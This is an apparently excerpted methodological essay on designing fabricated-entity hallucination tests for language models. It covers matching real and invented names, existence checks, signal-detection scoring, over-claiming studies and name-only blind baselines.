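The parts of names need balancing too. If "Bassett" appears in the names of 12 invented villages and one real one, it becomes a clue that a village is invented. Jung and Gonen's program uses each pattern, such as "Battle for", 20 times before removing names that exist, so it initially uses patterns that are rare in real names as often as common ones. Drawing parts in proportion to their use in real names would avoid this.

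### Inverted pairs for entities

Matching makes form a poor guide to the right answer. Inverted pairs, in which the real name looks odd and the invented one looks ordinary, can help show whether a model relies on form anyway, as they did with nonwords. For example, a tester could pair Ryme Intrinseca, a real village in Dorset, with the invented "Melbury Bassett". Galeone and colleagues set a precedent for the real names in such pairs by asking about real places that sound invented, such as Vanuatu.

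Real entities, unlike invented ones, are useful only if the model knows them, as most models know Vanuatu. If a model knows nothing about Ryme Intrinseca, a real village in England, it will refuse to answer whether it relies on recall or on the form of the name.

The tester should therefore take most of the odd real names from the better-known part of the registry, so that these entities are about as familiar to the model as the known entities in the matched pairs. Otherwise, a lower score on inverted pairs might only mean that the oddly named entities were less familiar to the model.

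Inverted pairs also need more candidates, since a very typical invented name is more likely to belong to something real. The tester should exclude these pairs when balancing the matched groups and report their results separately. With 200 inverted pairs, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a strong reliance on form.

### Using the same questions

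The real and invented names in a pair should go into the same question template with the same description. If the tester calls Melbury Osmond "a village in Dorset", the invented partner also has to be "a village in Dorset", because Bang and colleagues found that the place given with a name affects whether models accept it. Templates can differ between types of entity, as Jung and Gonen's do for events and technical terms, but not between real and invented entities of the same type.

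It helps to write the templates before choosing the names. A tester who already knows the real entities may write questions that fit the best-known facts about them and sound strange when asked about any other entity.

Using the same wording for real and invented entities does not control for cues in the names themselves. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, used the same three wordings to measure whether models believed that 24 real entities and 24 invented ones existed. Models could not tell from the wording which entities were real, but they might have been able to tell from invented names such as "orrenite" and the "Ondari River".

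### Checking that invented entities do not exist

In one of the largest checks of this kind, Jung and Gonen searched Dolma, a corpus of 2.3 trillion tokens containing web pages, academic papers, code, books and encyclopaedias. Their search tool is case-sensitive, so they looked for each name in four forms: as generated, all capitals, each word capitalised, and all lower case.

A name with no matches may still refer to something real. One of Jung and Gonen's invented events is the "Battle for Wagner". Union troops twice attacked Fort Wagner in South Carolina in 1863, during the American Civil War, and a model could reasonably treat the question as being about one of those battles. The four forms also miss "the battle for Wagner", which is how many writers would write the name mid-sentence.

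Dolma's coverage also ends in 2023, as Jung and Gonen point out, so a name missing from it could belong to something named since then. A web search can find more recent names and is practical for a small set. For types with a good registry, searching it gives stronger evidence than either, although it may miss new entries and alternative names.

The tester should also look for real names that are spelled or pronounced almost like the invented one. A model may mistake the invented name for a misspelling and describe the real entity, which makes its answer hard to score. Ku and Pierrehumbert kept 2,129 matched pairs after removing 2,012 candidates that sounded like real words. Van Rijn and colleagues instead searched for similar spellings among words with the same first and last three letters. For names, this shortcut would miss "Katherine" as a variant of "Catherine" because their first letters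 differ.

People are the hardest type of entity to check, because an ordinary given name and surname probably belong to somebody. Srinivas and colleagues searched for samples of their real and invented names in the Pile, the only corpus used to train the models they tested. Across eight kinds of question, the median number of matches in the main part of the corpus ranged from 112 to 1,989 for real names and from 0 to 2 for invented ones. The invented names that turned up most often were in questions about where people were born or died.

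A classifier trained on the models' activations was also worst at separating real from invented names in these questions. Srinivas and colleagues suggest that the mislabelled names may have made it less accurate. Invented people may also have had more realistic names than invented companies or products, which would have given the classifier fewer surface cues.

A registry makes it easier to confirm that an entity is invented. A tester cannot prove that nobody is called Michael Batkin, but can check that the name does not appear on a complete list of medallists. The tester then has to specify in the question that it is about a medallist, so that a model is not marked wrong for describing another person with that name.

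### How existence checks create a surface cue

Removing generated names that already exist can make the remaining ones look less natural, because natural combinations are the most likely to be in use. Suppose a program adds "Short Film Festival" to the names of 100 towns, and the 60 largest already have such a festival. Removing those 60 names leaves invented festivals only in the 40 smallest towns, so a model could reject many of them from town size alone.

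Stricter checks can make this worse. Tighidet and colleagues prompted a model to generate names and reject any that match real names in Italian, Arabic, Slavic languages or elsewhere, or that slightly change ordinary first names and surnames. Almost every real person's name would fail this check. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) excluded fictional words that also occur in any natural language, so that multilingual models would not misinterpret them. Both rules reduce confusion with real things, but they would give a fabricated-entity test unusually strange names.

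Selecting items by how well a model performs is also risky. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* started with 156 entities and dropped five, four of them made-up names, because Llama 3.3 70B misjudged whether they were real. Dropping them suited a study of how further training changes a model's beliefs, but in a fabricated-entity test it would remove the most convincing inventions.

To limit the problem, testers should check that invented names don't already exist before matching them, so that the distances are for the names they will use. They can also choose an entity type in which many natural names are unused. For example, a list of 103 medallists contains very few of the possible combinations of ordinary given names and surnames, so checking against it removes hardly any candidates.

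### Finding out what each model knows

A model should know nothing about an invented entity, but whether it knows a real one depends on the model. NameRank tests this by giving each of 36 models an entity's name and a short description, such as a person's job and field, and asking what the model knows about the entity. A second model then judges whether the answer contains a specific, correct fact that could not be guessed from the description. A score of 0.12 means that about four of the 36 models know the entity.

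A tester can use the score to choose entities at different levels of fame, but not to label which ones a particular model knows. An entity with a score of 0.5 is known to 18 of the 36 models. Results varied most across models for competition winners and lesser-known academics, the kind of obscure real entities a fabricated-entity test needs.

A model may also fail to recognise an entity that appears in its training data. Models whose training data extended past the publication of a technical report on DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, recognised the report's listed contributors only 12% of the time. Counting how often a name occurs in a corpus therefore can't replace testing the model.

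For one experiment, the researchers labelled an entity as known if the model did not refuse and its answer scored at least 0.15 against a reference answer. They labelled it as unknown if the model refused or scored below 0.05, and left out the entities in between. Leaving out uncertain cases is sensible, but a fabricated-entity test should not use refusals as labels. A cautious model might refuse a question about an athlete even when it could answer correctly. The test would then label the athlete as unknown and treat the refusal as correct.

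A better way is to require the model to answer when labelling the entities, and to use different questions in the test itself. For example, the tester could label each entity by asking three multiple-choice questions about it, each with four options. A model guessing at random would have a 1 in 64 chance of getting all three right. The answers should not be guessable from the entity's name, so a Polish athlete's nationality would be a poor choice.

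The labels will still contain some errors. Rewording the question in the NameRank study changed about one verdict in ten. The choice of judge mattered more. Gemini 3 Flash counted 57% of a sample of answers as showing recognition, while GPT-5.1 counted 42% of the same sample. Asking in several ways and dropping entities with inconsistent results should make the labels more reliable.

Testers should put invented names through the same recognition test, as the NameRank researchers did with 45 fictional people, projects and papers. If an invented name scores well above zero, they should check it again, because the entity may exist or its name may reveal a fact about it, as a paper's title can.

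If a pair's real entity is labeled as unknown to the model, the model should decline both questions, and a difference in refusal rates between real and invented entities suggests that something other than recall is involved. If the real entity is labeled as known, the model should answer the question about it and decline the one about the invented entity. A test needs both kinds of pair, because a model that refused every question would score perfectly on the first kind.

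### Replacing items as they age

An invented name can become unsuitable if someone gives it to a real company or festival, or if the published test ends up in a later model's training data. If that data includes the list of fakes, the model could pass by remembering the list.

Text that treats an invented entity as real has the opposite effect. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, researchers trained Qwen3-14B on documents about a made-up company called Nexus Research and its language model, PRISM-4. Qwen's probability that these entities were real rose from 25% to 95%. The training also affected made-up names that were not in the documents. Qwen's average probability was 87 percentage points higher for real entities than for made-up ones before the training, but only 31 points higher afterwards. Testers should therefore retest a model after any further training, even if the new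 documents don't mention the test items.

The simplest protection is to publish the procedure and keep the current names private. For this reason, Jung and Gonen designed their program to produce new names. Van Rijn and colleagues automated their vocabulary test partly because older tests had so few words that people retaking them could remember the items.

Each new set needs the same distance limits and levels of fame. Test builders have to repeat the existence checks shortly before using the set. They also have to recheck how famous the real entities are, because an obscure athlete may have become famous.

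Testers can look for a leak in an old set by running it and a new set on the same model. A better score on the old set may suggest a leak, but its items may also be easier. To check, testers can run both sets on an earlier model whose training ended before the old set was published. If that model scores equally well on both sets and the newer model does better on the old one, a leak is the likely explanation.

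### The cost of closer matching

Closer matching leaves fewer items. Suppose a tester starts with 1,000 villages and finds a partner for 900 of them within a distance of 1.0, but for only 400 within 0.3. Tightening the limit from 1.0 to 0.3 would raise the standard error of a refusal rate near 50% from about 1.7 to 2.5 percentage points.

The remaining names are also less representative. Few recombined names would closely resemble Ryme Intrinseca, so villages with distinctive names would tend to drop out, leaving mostly plain ones. A model's score would then reflect how it handles plain village names, and might not hold for the full range of places people ask about. Making more candidates helps only up to a point, because the existence check removes many of the most natural ones.

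To find out whether the closer match is worth losing 500 villages, a tester can pair each of the 400 villages that have a close partner with a more distant candidate as well, then ask the model about both candidates. Using the same villages keeps the real names constant. If the model refuses the distant candidates much more often, their form is probably helping it identify them as invented, and the stricter limit is justified. If it refuses both about equally often, the tester can use the looser limit and keep all 900 villages.

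## Asking the questions and scoring the answers

The simplest score for a fabricated-entity test is the hallucination rate, the share of questions about invented entities that a model answers instead of declining. Jung and Gonen use it for their main results. But a model that declined every question would get a perfect 0%, so a low rate may mean that the model can tell invented entities from real ones, or only that it often declines questions about both.

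Suppose model A answers questions about 90% of the real entities it knows and 30% of the invented ones, while model B answers for 60% and 5%. B looks six times as reliable if we score only the invented entities, but it declines 40% of the questions it could have answered.

### Separating discrimination from caution

Psychologists separate these two things with signal detection theory. The theory assumes that each name produces some degree of familiarity, and that the model answers whenever the familiarity exceeds a threshold. Real names produce more familiarity on average, but the two ranges overlap, so any threshold leads to some mistakes. The hit rate, H, is the share of known real entities about which the model answers. The false-alarm rate, F, is the same share for invented entities. Two measures follow from them:

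d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. The first measure, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average familiarity of real and invented names, in standard deviations. The second, c, is the position of the threshold. It is negative for a model that answers readily and positive for a cautious one.

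| | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1.282 | −0.524 | 1.81 | −0.38 |
| Model B | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.253 | −1.645 | 1.90 | 0.70 |

The two models are about equally good at telling real entities from invented ones and differ mainly in caution. With 100 entities of each kind, the standard error of the difference in d′ would be about 0.33, so a gap of 0.09 could easily be due to chance. If model A became cautious enough to answer only 5% of the questions about invented entities, it would still answer about 56% of the questions about known real ones, close to B's 60%. A hospital might still prefer the current B, because a made-up drug dose does more harm than a refusal.

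The hit rate (H) should include only real entities that the tester has already confirmed the model knows. Otherwise, a low H could reflect missing knowledge instead of caution.

The formula also breaks down when a model makes no mistakes, because z(0) is minus infinity. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of answers and 1 to the number of questions. A model with no false alarms in 100 questions then has an F of 0.5/101 and a z(F) of −2.58. If it has no false alarms in 1,000 questions, z(F) is −3.29, so the longer test alone raises d′ by 0.7. Comparisons between strong models therefore need question sets of the same size.

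### How judging by form can earn a high score

A high d′ shows that a model treats real and invented entities differently, but not why. The classifier that Brzezinka trained on the letters of Polish names had an AUROC of 0.786. Under the assumptions above, d′ equals √2 × z(AUROC), or about 1.1 for this classifier, so a model could reach that score from spelling alone.

Testers can expose this by calculating d′ separately for matched and inverted pairs. The table shows two imaginary models that score equally well on an ordinary test, one relying entirely on recall and the other entirely on form.

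| | Ordinary test | Matched pairs | Inverted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall: H and F | 0.90, 0.30 | 0.90, 0.30 | 0.90, 0.30 |
| Recall: d′ | 1.81 | 1.81 | 1.81 |
| Form: H and F | 0.90, 0.30 | 0.60, 0.60 | 0.30, 0.90 |
| Form: d′ | 1.81 | 0 | −1.81 |

A real model probably uses both, so its d′ would be somewhat lower on inverted pairs than on matched pairs. The size of the drop indicates how much the model relies on form, provided it knows the real entities in both sets equally well.

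d′ can also compare obscure real entities with invented ones. A model that relies on recall should score about 0, while a large positive score would suggest that the invented names looked fake. The refusal rates that Brzezinka found for Gemma-4-12B correspond to a d′ of 1.06 between famous and invented athletes, and −0.52 between obscure and invented ones. The second figure has a standard error of about 0.3, so the true value could be 0 but is unlikely to be large and positive.

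### Vocabulary tests with nonwords

Yes/no vocabulary tests for language learners have long had the same scoring problem, because learners mark the words they know and can claim words they don't. *Disease vocabulary size as a surrogate marker for physicians’ disease knowledge volume* explains that the linguists Meara and Buxton proposed adding nonwords to the list and using false alarms, the nonwords a learner claims to know, to correct the score.

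Suppose a learner knows a proportion k of the real words and accepts all of them. Suppose the learner also accepts unknown real words as often as nonwords, which is F. Then H = k + (1 − k)F, and rearranging gives:

k = (H − F) / (1 − F)

A learner who accepts 70% of the words and 20% of the nonwords would know (0.7 − 0.2) / 0.8, or about 63% of the words.

Some tests subtract points for each nonword a learner accepts. *Vocabulary Size Is a Key Factor in Predicting Second Language Lexical Encoding* describes X_Lex, a test with 20 words from each of five frequency bands. A learner who accepts every word and three nonwords gets 17 out of 20 in each band, for an estimated vocabulary of 4,250 words out of 5,000.

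The choice of rule can change which model looks better:

| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | 30% | 5% |
| H − F | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| (H − F) / (1 − F) | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| d′ | 1.81 | 1.90 |

Meara and Buxton's formula gives A a much higher score than B because it counts nearly every refusal as ignorance. That is reasonable in a vocabulary test, where nobody has checked beforehand which words the learner knows. In a fabricated-entity test, the tester has already checked what the model knows, so the formula would wrongly count B's caution as ignorance.

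Yes/no vocabulary tests also have known weaknesses. *The Polish vocabulary size test* lists overconfidence, the wish to seem knowledgeable and high false-alarm rates. For some words in that test, people who claim to know the word must also pick a synonym from four options. A tester can similarly check whether a model's answers about real entities are correct, because a model that answers wrongly about a real athlete has not shown knowledge of that athlete.

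False alarms also depend on which nonwords the test contains. Alfter (2020), in *An exploratory study of L1-specific non-words*, tested 15 learners of Swedish on nonwords that looked either Swedish or English. The three beginners rejected 65% to 90% of the English-looking nonwords but only 20% to 48% of the Swedish-looking ones, a large gap, though the study is tiny. So two fabricated-entity tests with different invented names can give the same model very different scores.

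The proportion of real items matters too. Van Rijn and colleagues criticise LexTALE, a widely used vocabulary test, for having twice as many words as nonwords. Someone who accepted every item would classify two-thirds of them correctly, but their H and F would be equal, so a d′ of 0 would reveal the strategy.

### Over-claiming

Psychologists have also used invented items to study people who exaggerate their knowledge. This work is closer to a fabricated-entity test because the items include people, events and products as well as words. One early version, a 1972 consumer survey, contained only invented items, so it could not separate exaggeration from knowledge.

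*The Over-Claiming Technique* (Paulhus, Harms and colleagues, 2003) added real items. Its questionnaire has ten categories, each with 12 real items and three invented ones, and respondents rate their familiarity with each item from 0 to 6. With any rating above 0 counted as a claim, 137 students claimed 44% of the real items and 25% of the invented ones. These overall rates correspond to a d′ of about 0.52 and a c of about 0.41.

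The researchers then calculated d′ and c at each of the six cutoffs on the scale and averaged the results. A tester can do the same by asking a model to rate its knowledge of each entity, as Münch and colleagues did with bacteria. This also checks the theory, because d′ should stay roughly constant across cutoffs.

Paulhus and colleagues rejected the false-alarm rate as a measure of exaggeration because it often rises and falls with the hit rate. It also uses only a fifth of the responses. The two signal detection measures appeared to capture different things, since accuracy was associated with intelligence test scores (a standardised coefficient of 0.52) and the tendency to claim items with narcissism (0.35).

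Later work casts doubt on the second interpretation. Ludeke and Makransky (2016), in *Does the Over-Claiming Questionnaire measure over-claiming?*, tested 704 adults and compared their descriptions of themselves with ratings by people who knew them and with an ability test. People who claimed to know more invented items tended to answer carelessly, but they did not misrepresent themselves more. Likewise, c measures how readily a model answers, but not why. Either training that rewards guessing or a failure to follow instructions could produce the same value.

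Ackerman and Ellingsen (2014), in *Vocabulary overclaiming*, point out that people who claim to know a real item may not know it, and that the choice of invented items affects how many people claim to know them. They added an objective vocabulary test and found that people's claims were generally accurate. People of higher ability over-claimed slightly more, in contrast to the findings of studies that had not checked what people knew.

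Instructions can also change the results. Paulhus and colleagues told some students that certain items did not exist and others only that certain items were very difficult. The students who noticed the warning claimed to know less. A sentence such as "Some of these entities may not exist" would probably make a model more cautious too, so testers should give all models the same instructions and calculate c with and without the warning.

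The best-known use of invented items is in PISA, an international assessment of 15-year-old students. Its 2012 questionnaire asked students how well they knew a list of mathematical concepts, three of which, including "declarative fraction", do not exist. In a separate study, *Overclaiming is not related to dark triad personality traits*, 64% of 168 participants claimed some knowledge of at least one invented mathematical concept. This kind of percentage depends heavily on the number of invented items. If participants had a 29% chance of claiming each of three items independently, about 64% would claim at least one.

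### Questions that presuppose existence

A question can check directly whether an item is real, as in a vocabulary test, or presuppose that it is, as in "Who signed the Treaty of Valmora?" Jung and Gonen compared the two kinds, using existence questions such as "Is 'X' a real event?" and presupposing questions about what the concept means, when it happened or emerged, and where. The table gives the hallucination rates of six widely used open models on the full set of invented concepts.

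| Model | Existence | Meaning | Date | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0% | 13.8% | 1.4% | 4.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.0% | 11.0% | 9.0% | 11.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.8% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 13.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.2% | 24.5% | 12.5% | 20.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.8% | 50.5% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 46.5% | 86.7% | 76.7% | 83.5% |
| Average | 16.2% | 33.4% | 22.0% | 28.7% |

On average, the models hallucinated about twice as often on questions about meaning as on questions about existence. Jung and Gonen conclude that models are more likely to make things up when a question presupposes that the concept exists. This is plausible, but the questions also differ in how easily a model can guess an answer. The words in "levamisole dermatitis", for example, suggest a meaning but not a date. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly said that 10% of the concepts existed but supplied a date for only 1.4%,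 so presupposing existence does not always increase hallucination.

The comparison would be cleaner if both versions asked for the same fact, such as "Who signed the Treaty of Valmora?" and "Was there a Treaty of Valmora, and if so, who signed it?" The tester should also use both versions to ask about real treaties. If the presupposition only makes the model more likely to answer, H and F will both rise and d′ will stay about the same. If d′ falls, the presupposition has made the model worse at telling real treaties from invented ones.

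The gap between question types was especially large for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that reasons before it answers. At its low reasoning setting, it accepted 4% to 5% of the concepts when asked whether they existed, but gave a place for 73% to 80% of them. The rates were lower at the medium setting, but the model often ran out of space while reasoning and finished only about 25% of the place questions about terms and 52% of those about entities. The scores cover only finished answers, so they are weak evidence that more reasoning helps.

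Jung and Gonen also found that larger or more specialised models were not always more reliable. When asked what invented terms meant, Llama 3 70B gave a meaning for 51% of them and the 8B version for 26%. SaulLM, a legal model, hallucinated on 90% of questions about invented legal terms, compared with 64% for the general model on which it is based. But MedGemma hallucinated on 47% of questions about invented medical terms, compared with 90% for its general counterpart. The researchers did not ask the 70B model or the specialised models about real concepts, so these differences could come from caution, the ability to tell real terms from invented ones, or both.

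Most of the eight other models declined far more often on invented concepts than on common real ones. But caution probably explains part of the low hallucination rates of the two Qwen models, as it does for Llama 3.1 8B, because all three also tended to decline more often on real concepts.

### Deciding what counts as declining

Many responses are neither a plain answer nor a plain refusal. Jung and Gonen count five kinds of response as abstention. The model may express uncertainty, suggest that the user meant something else, ask for context, or guess a meaning from the parts of the name. It may also treat the concept as real but say that the question doesn't apply to it, for example because the concept has no particular date. Counting this last kind as abstention is generous, because the model has still accepted an invented concept. A stricter rule would raise some of the hallucination rates.

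A response can also decline the question and still contain made-up facts, which a tester who records only whether the model declined would miss. Qwen 3 8B wrote that there was no well-documented "Delta Air train crash", then described a supposed 2017 incident in which a train derailment grounded a Delta plane. Jung and Gonen inspected 64 abstentions by hand and found specific claims about related things in 23 and false claims in 11, or 17.2% of the total. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 10% to 28%.

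Large tests need another language model to sort the responses. Jung and Gonen used Gemini 2.5 Flash and compared its verdicts on 120 responses with those of four people. The model agreed with the group about as well as each person did. But they also used it to judge its own answers, and they told it in the instructions that the term did not exist. A tester who wants to compare H and F should use the same instructions for both and not tell the judge which entities are real.

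Small judging errors matter most for the best models. Suppose a model answers 1% of the questions about invented entities, and the judge mistakes 3% of its refusals for answers. The measured F would be about 4%, and d′ would fall by almost 0.6. When false alarms are this rare, people can check every one by hand.

Checking answers about real entities is harder because the judge has to establish whether each answer is true. The judge in *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) searches the web and reads the sources that a model cites. On about 120 claims, it agreed with two human annotators' final verdict 97% of the time on whether the cited source was correct, but 88% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. Before settling their differences, the annotators agreed with each other 94% and 93% of the time, respectively.

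### When the model can search the web

The disease vocabulary test comes with a recommendation to give it on paper, because doctors could quickly identify the invented diseases with a search engine. Similarly, Jung and Gonen noticed that web search often helps commercial chatbots decline questions about invented concepts, probably because the search finds nothing.

A test with search therefore measures how well a model interprets search results, not what it can recall. Users of chatbots with search may care more about that, but it doesn't show how the same model behaves without search, for example in a hospital that restricts internet access for privacy. Search may also help less with obscure real entities, because it can return a few pages that don't contain the fact the user wants.

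Fan and colleagues studied a related problem, measuring how search affects the sources that models cite in long answers. They asked models questions about research and checked whether each cited source existed, was cited with the right details, and supported the claim.

| Model | Wrong or non-existent source | Source doesn't support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% |
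| The same with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| The same with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Search removed most of the bad references but left many unsupported claims. A model that does well on a fabricated-entity test when using search may therefore still make things up about real sources. The models tested date from late 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them, so current rates may be lower.

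### Whether invented entities can stand in for obscure real ones

Few users ask about things that don't exist, so the value of a fabricated-entity test depends largely on whether it predicts how a model handles obscure real entities. Jung and Gonen argue that it does, citing a correlation of 0.755 between abstention rates on invented concepts and on rare real ones. Most models also declined to answer in similar ways for both, for example by expressing uncertainty or asking for context.

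Fan and colleagues asked models short-answer questions about invented artworks and research papers, and about real but little-known ones, such as paintings from local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. Each group had 50 questions, and the templates were the same for real and invented items. Models tended to decline the questions about invented items but to give wrong answers about the real ones, and the gap was large.

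These results are compatible, because two rates can be correlated across models and still differ in level. If three models decline 90%, 80% and 70% of questions about invented entities and 50%, 40% and 30% of those about obscure real ones, the correlation is 1 even though the rates differ by 40 percentage points for each model. Jung and Gonen's correlation comes from only eight models, and some of it may reflect general caution, since a model that declines readily will decline both kinds of question.

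The studies also used different degrees of obscurity. Jung and Gonen's rare concepts had at most 15 exact matches in a very large corpus. A paper with 40 citations appears in 40 reference lists and probably on many other web pages, so a model is more likely to have learned something about it. Fan and colleagues suggest that such traces cause the problem, because a model with some information about an entity has some chance of guessing correctly. This fits Anthropic's finding that artificially activating the "known answer" components in Claude 3.5 Haiku made it invent facts about an unknown person.

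Surface cues could produce the same gap. The invented titles may have looked less natural than the real ones, and Fan and colleagues report no name-only baseline. Repeating the experiment with closely matched titles would help decide between the explanations. If models then declined about as often on real papers as on invented ones, surface cues in the titles probably caused the original gap. If they still answered wrongly about the real papers, partial familiarity would be the better explanation.

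In the same experiment, the effect of reasoning also varied by model. GPT-5.2 declined more often with reasoning than without, especially on obscure real items, while the DeepSeek models tended to decline less often with it. Models could therefore rank differently on invented entities than on obscure real ones.

Invented entities are useful for comparing models' general tendency to answer without knowledge, but hallucination rates on them can understate how often models make things up about obscure real things. To estimate that, a tester has to include questions about obscure real entities and count correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately. If a model answers 15 of 50 such questions correctly, answers 20 wrongly and declines 15, it answers 40% of the questions wrongly, and 57% of the answers it gives are wrong.

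## How much can be predicted from the name alone

Matching removes only the surface cues that a tester has thought to measure. The tester should therefore also train a name-only baseline, which is a classifier trained only on the names, without access to the tested model, and report its AUROC beside every result. If this baseline scores 0.75, a probe that also scores 0.75 is no evidence that the model recalls anything, because the surface form of the names is enough to reach that score.

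A name's score counts only if the classifier was not trained on that name. In five-fold cross-validation, the tester divides the names into five groups, trains the classifier on four, scores the fifth, and repeats until every name has a score. The baseline is the AUROC of these held-out scores.

Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, recommend a similar check for benchmarks about images and videos. They trained a language model by cross-validation on the benchmark itself, using only the text of the questions. On VSI-Bench, a test of spatial understanding, its score rose from 24.7 to 42.7. An untrained model can miss patterns in the questions that help predict the answers. Before training, the model scored 25.5 on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions and 24.2 on another benchmark, MMStar, but training added 13.6 points to the first score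 and only 5.4 to the second. Similarly, a list of invented names can look fine to readers and still contain a pattern that a classifier could learn.

### A ladder of baselines

One score does not show where a cue lies, so it helps to train several classifiers, each with more information than the last.

| Baseline | What the classifier receives | What it can pick up |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Number of letters, words and tokens | Long names, names that split into many tokens |
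| Letter sequences | Counts of sequences of one to five characters, including spaces | Odd spellings, favourite endings, capitals, accents |
| Word frequencies | How often each word of the name occurs in a large body of text | Rare or made-up parts |
| Text encoder | Numbers from a small model that represents the meaning of a text | Clashing meanings, odd word order |

If the four baselines score 0.51, 0.66, 0.67 and 0.68, most of the cue is in the spelling, and the tester can check which letter sequences the classifier weights most heavily. Brzezinka's classifier for Polish names was a letter-based baseline.

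The features must not contain the answer. They would if, for example, a tester counted how many real names in the set share a word with each name and accidentally included the name itself. Brown and colleagues suggest checking that shuffling the labels of the held-out items leaves all their features unchanged.

A weak baseline can give false reassurance that surface cues don't explain a result. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) compares its probes with a classifier based on word counts and text length. The classifier reached an AUROC of only 0.564 to 0.585 in predicting how a model would judge and revise its answers. Length and individual words are therefore unlikely to explain the probes' success, but a text encoder might have predicted better from the same text.

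### Names that share parts

Splitting the names into random groups can make the baseline too high. If "Valmora" appears in eight invented names and six of them are in the training data, the classifier will learn to label any name containing that word as invented. It will then get the other two right by using a pattern specific to this list.

Random groups can also make the baseline too low. Melbury Osmond is real and its partner, "Melbury Bassett", is invented. If only the real name is in the training data, the word "Melbury" suggests the wrong answer for the invented one. In a set with many such pairs, this effect could push the AUROC below 0.5 or hide a real cue by cancelling it out.

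The tester can fix this by keeping names that share a distinctive part in the same group, and by keeping both members of each pair together. Words like "Festival" would link almost every name, so the tester can ignore them when forming groups, as long as they appear equally often in real and invented names.

The effect of grouping varies. When Brown and colleagues kept all questions about one scene together, the score of a classifier with hand-made features fell from 43.0 to 38.8, but the language model's gain from training fell only from 17.9 to 17.0 points. They recommend reporting both kinds of split.

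The grouped score is the fairer comparison for a tested model's answers, because the model has not trained on the tester's list and can't have learned that "Valmora" means "invented" there. A probe does train on the list and, like the baseline, could have learned such associations. If the researcher split the probe's data at random, the baseline therefore needs the same random split.

### Blind baselines in membership inference

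Membership inference is the task of guessing whether a text was in a model's training data. Researchers test their methods on texts that were in the data (members) and texts that were not (non-members). A fabricated-entity test is similar, with real entities as the members and invented ones as the non-members. In both cases, the two groups usually come from different sources, which a classifier may be able to tell apart.

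Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, trained simple classifiers on the texts alone. These "blind" classifiers beat the best published result on all eight test sets they examined, including these five:

| Test set | Measure | Best published method | Blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Members found at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
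| BookMIA | AUROC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wiki | AUROC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Gutenberg | Members found at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| LAION-MI | Members found at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 8.9% |

WikiMIA's members are Wikipedia pages about events before 2017, and its non-members are about events after the start of 2023. Looking for dates in the text was enough to find 52.3% of the members. The Gutenberg set avoids this problem by using only books first published between 1850 and 1910, but the website changed its standard preface between the two collections, so one clue was whether a link ended in ".htm" or ".html".

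The blind classifiers had an advantage because they trained on labelled examples from each set. Some also beat the published methods only narrowly. When Das and colleagues put all of each author's books in either the training or the test data, the blind classifier's BookMIA score fell from 0.914 to 0.803, below the published 0.880. A published method could also score below a blind classifier and still detect some true membership. But these sets don't show how much of its score comes from membership, and a fabricated-entity test without a name-only baseline has the same problem.

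The problem persisted in newer datasets. *FiMMIA* (Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova, 2025) extended the check to images and recent texts. Its blind classifiers scored 0.999 on WikiMIA-24 and 0.991 on the image set VL-MIA-Flickr. On WikiMIA-hard they scored only 0.577, compared with a published 0.640, so careful collection can make these cues much weaker.

Wahdany, Cresswell and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models*, use a different kind of blind baseline. They study models that make predictions from tables of data, and try to infer which tables a model trained on. They alter each table in various ways, record the model's responses, and train a classifier on them. For the baseline, they repeat the procedure with a substitute model that trained on other data. The classifier scored 0.994 with the original model and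 0.689 with the substitute. The substitute had seen none of the tables, so its score must come from differences between the tables the original model trained on and those it didn't. The remaining 0.306 (calculated before rounding) is better evidence of membership.

In a harder version, where the researchers had no examples of member tables, the original model scored 0.652 and the substitute scored 0.442. Wahdany and colleagues report the difference, 0.210, as the true signal. This may exaggerate the evidence, because the original model was only 0.152 above chance and the substitute was below chance.

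A tester could adapt this method by asking an older model about invented people and about real people who became known only after its training ended. The older model can't recall anything about either group, so if its answers differ between them, something in the names or questions must be causing the difference. The newer model may respond differently to those cues, so this check works best alongside a classifier.

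Random assignment would prevent the problem. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, describe a news publisher that adds a random nine-digit number to each article. To find out later whether a model trained on an article, the publisher ranks that article's number among all N possible numbers by how well the model predicts them. If the model never trained on the article, the chance that its number ranks in the top k is at most k/N. A tester can't decide at random which villages exist, so a test with real entities never has this guarantee.

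### Formatting in tests of machine-text detectors

Some programs try to detect whether a person or a language model wrote a text. In *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026) audited ten datasets of scientific documents for testing such programs. They trained a classifier on 27 features, such as sentence length, punctuation and line breaks, none of which reveals the words in a text. Its macro-F1, which weights both classes equally and is 1 for a perfect classifier, ranged from 0.833 to 0.997.

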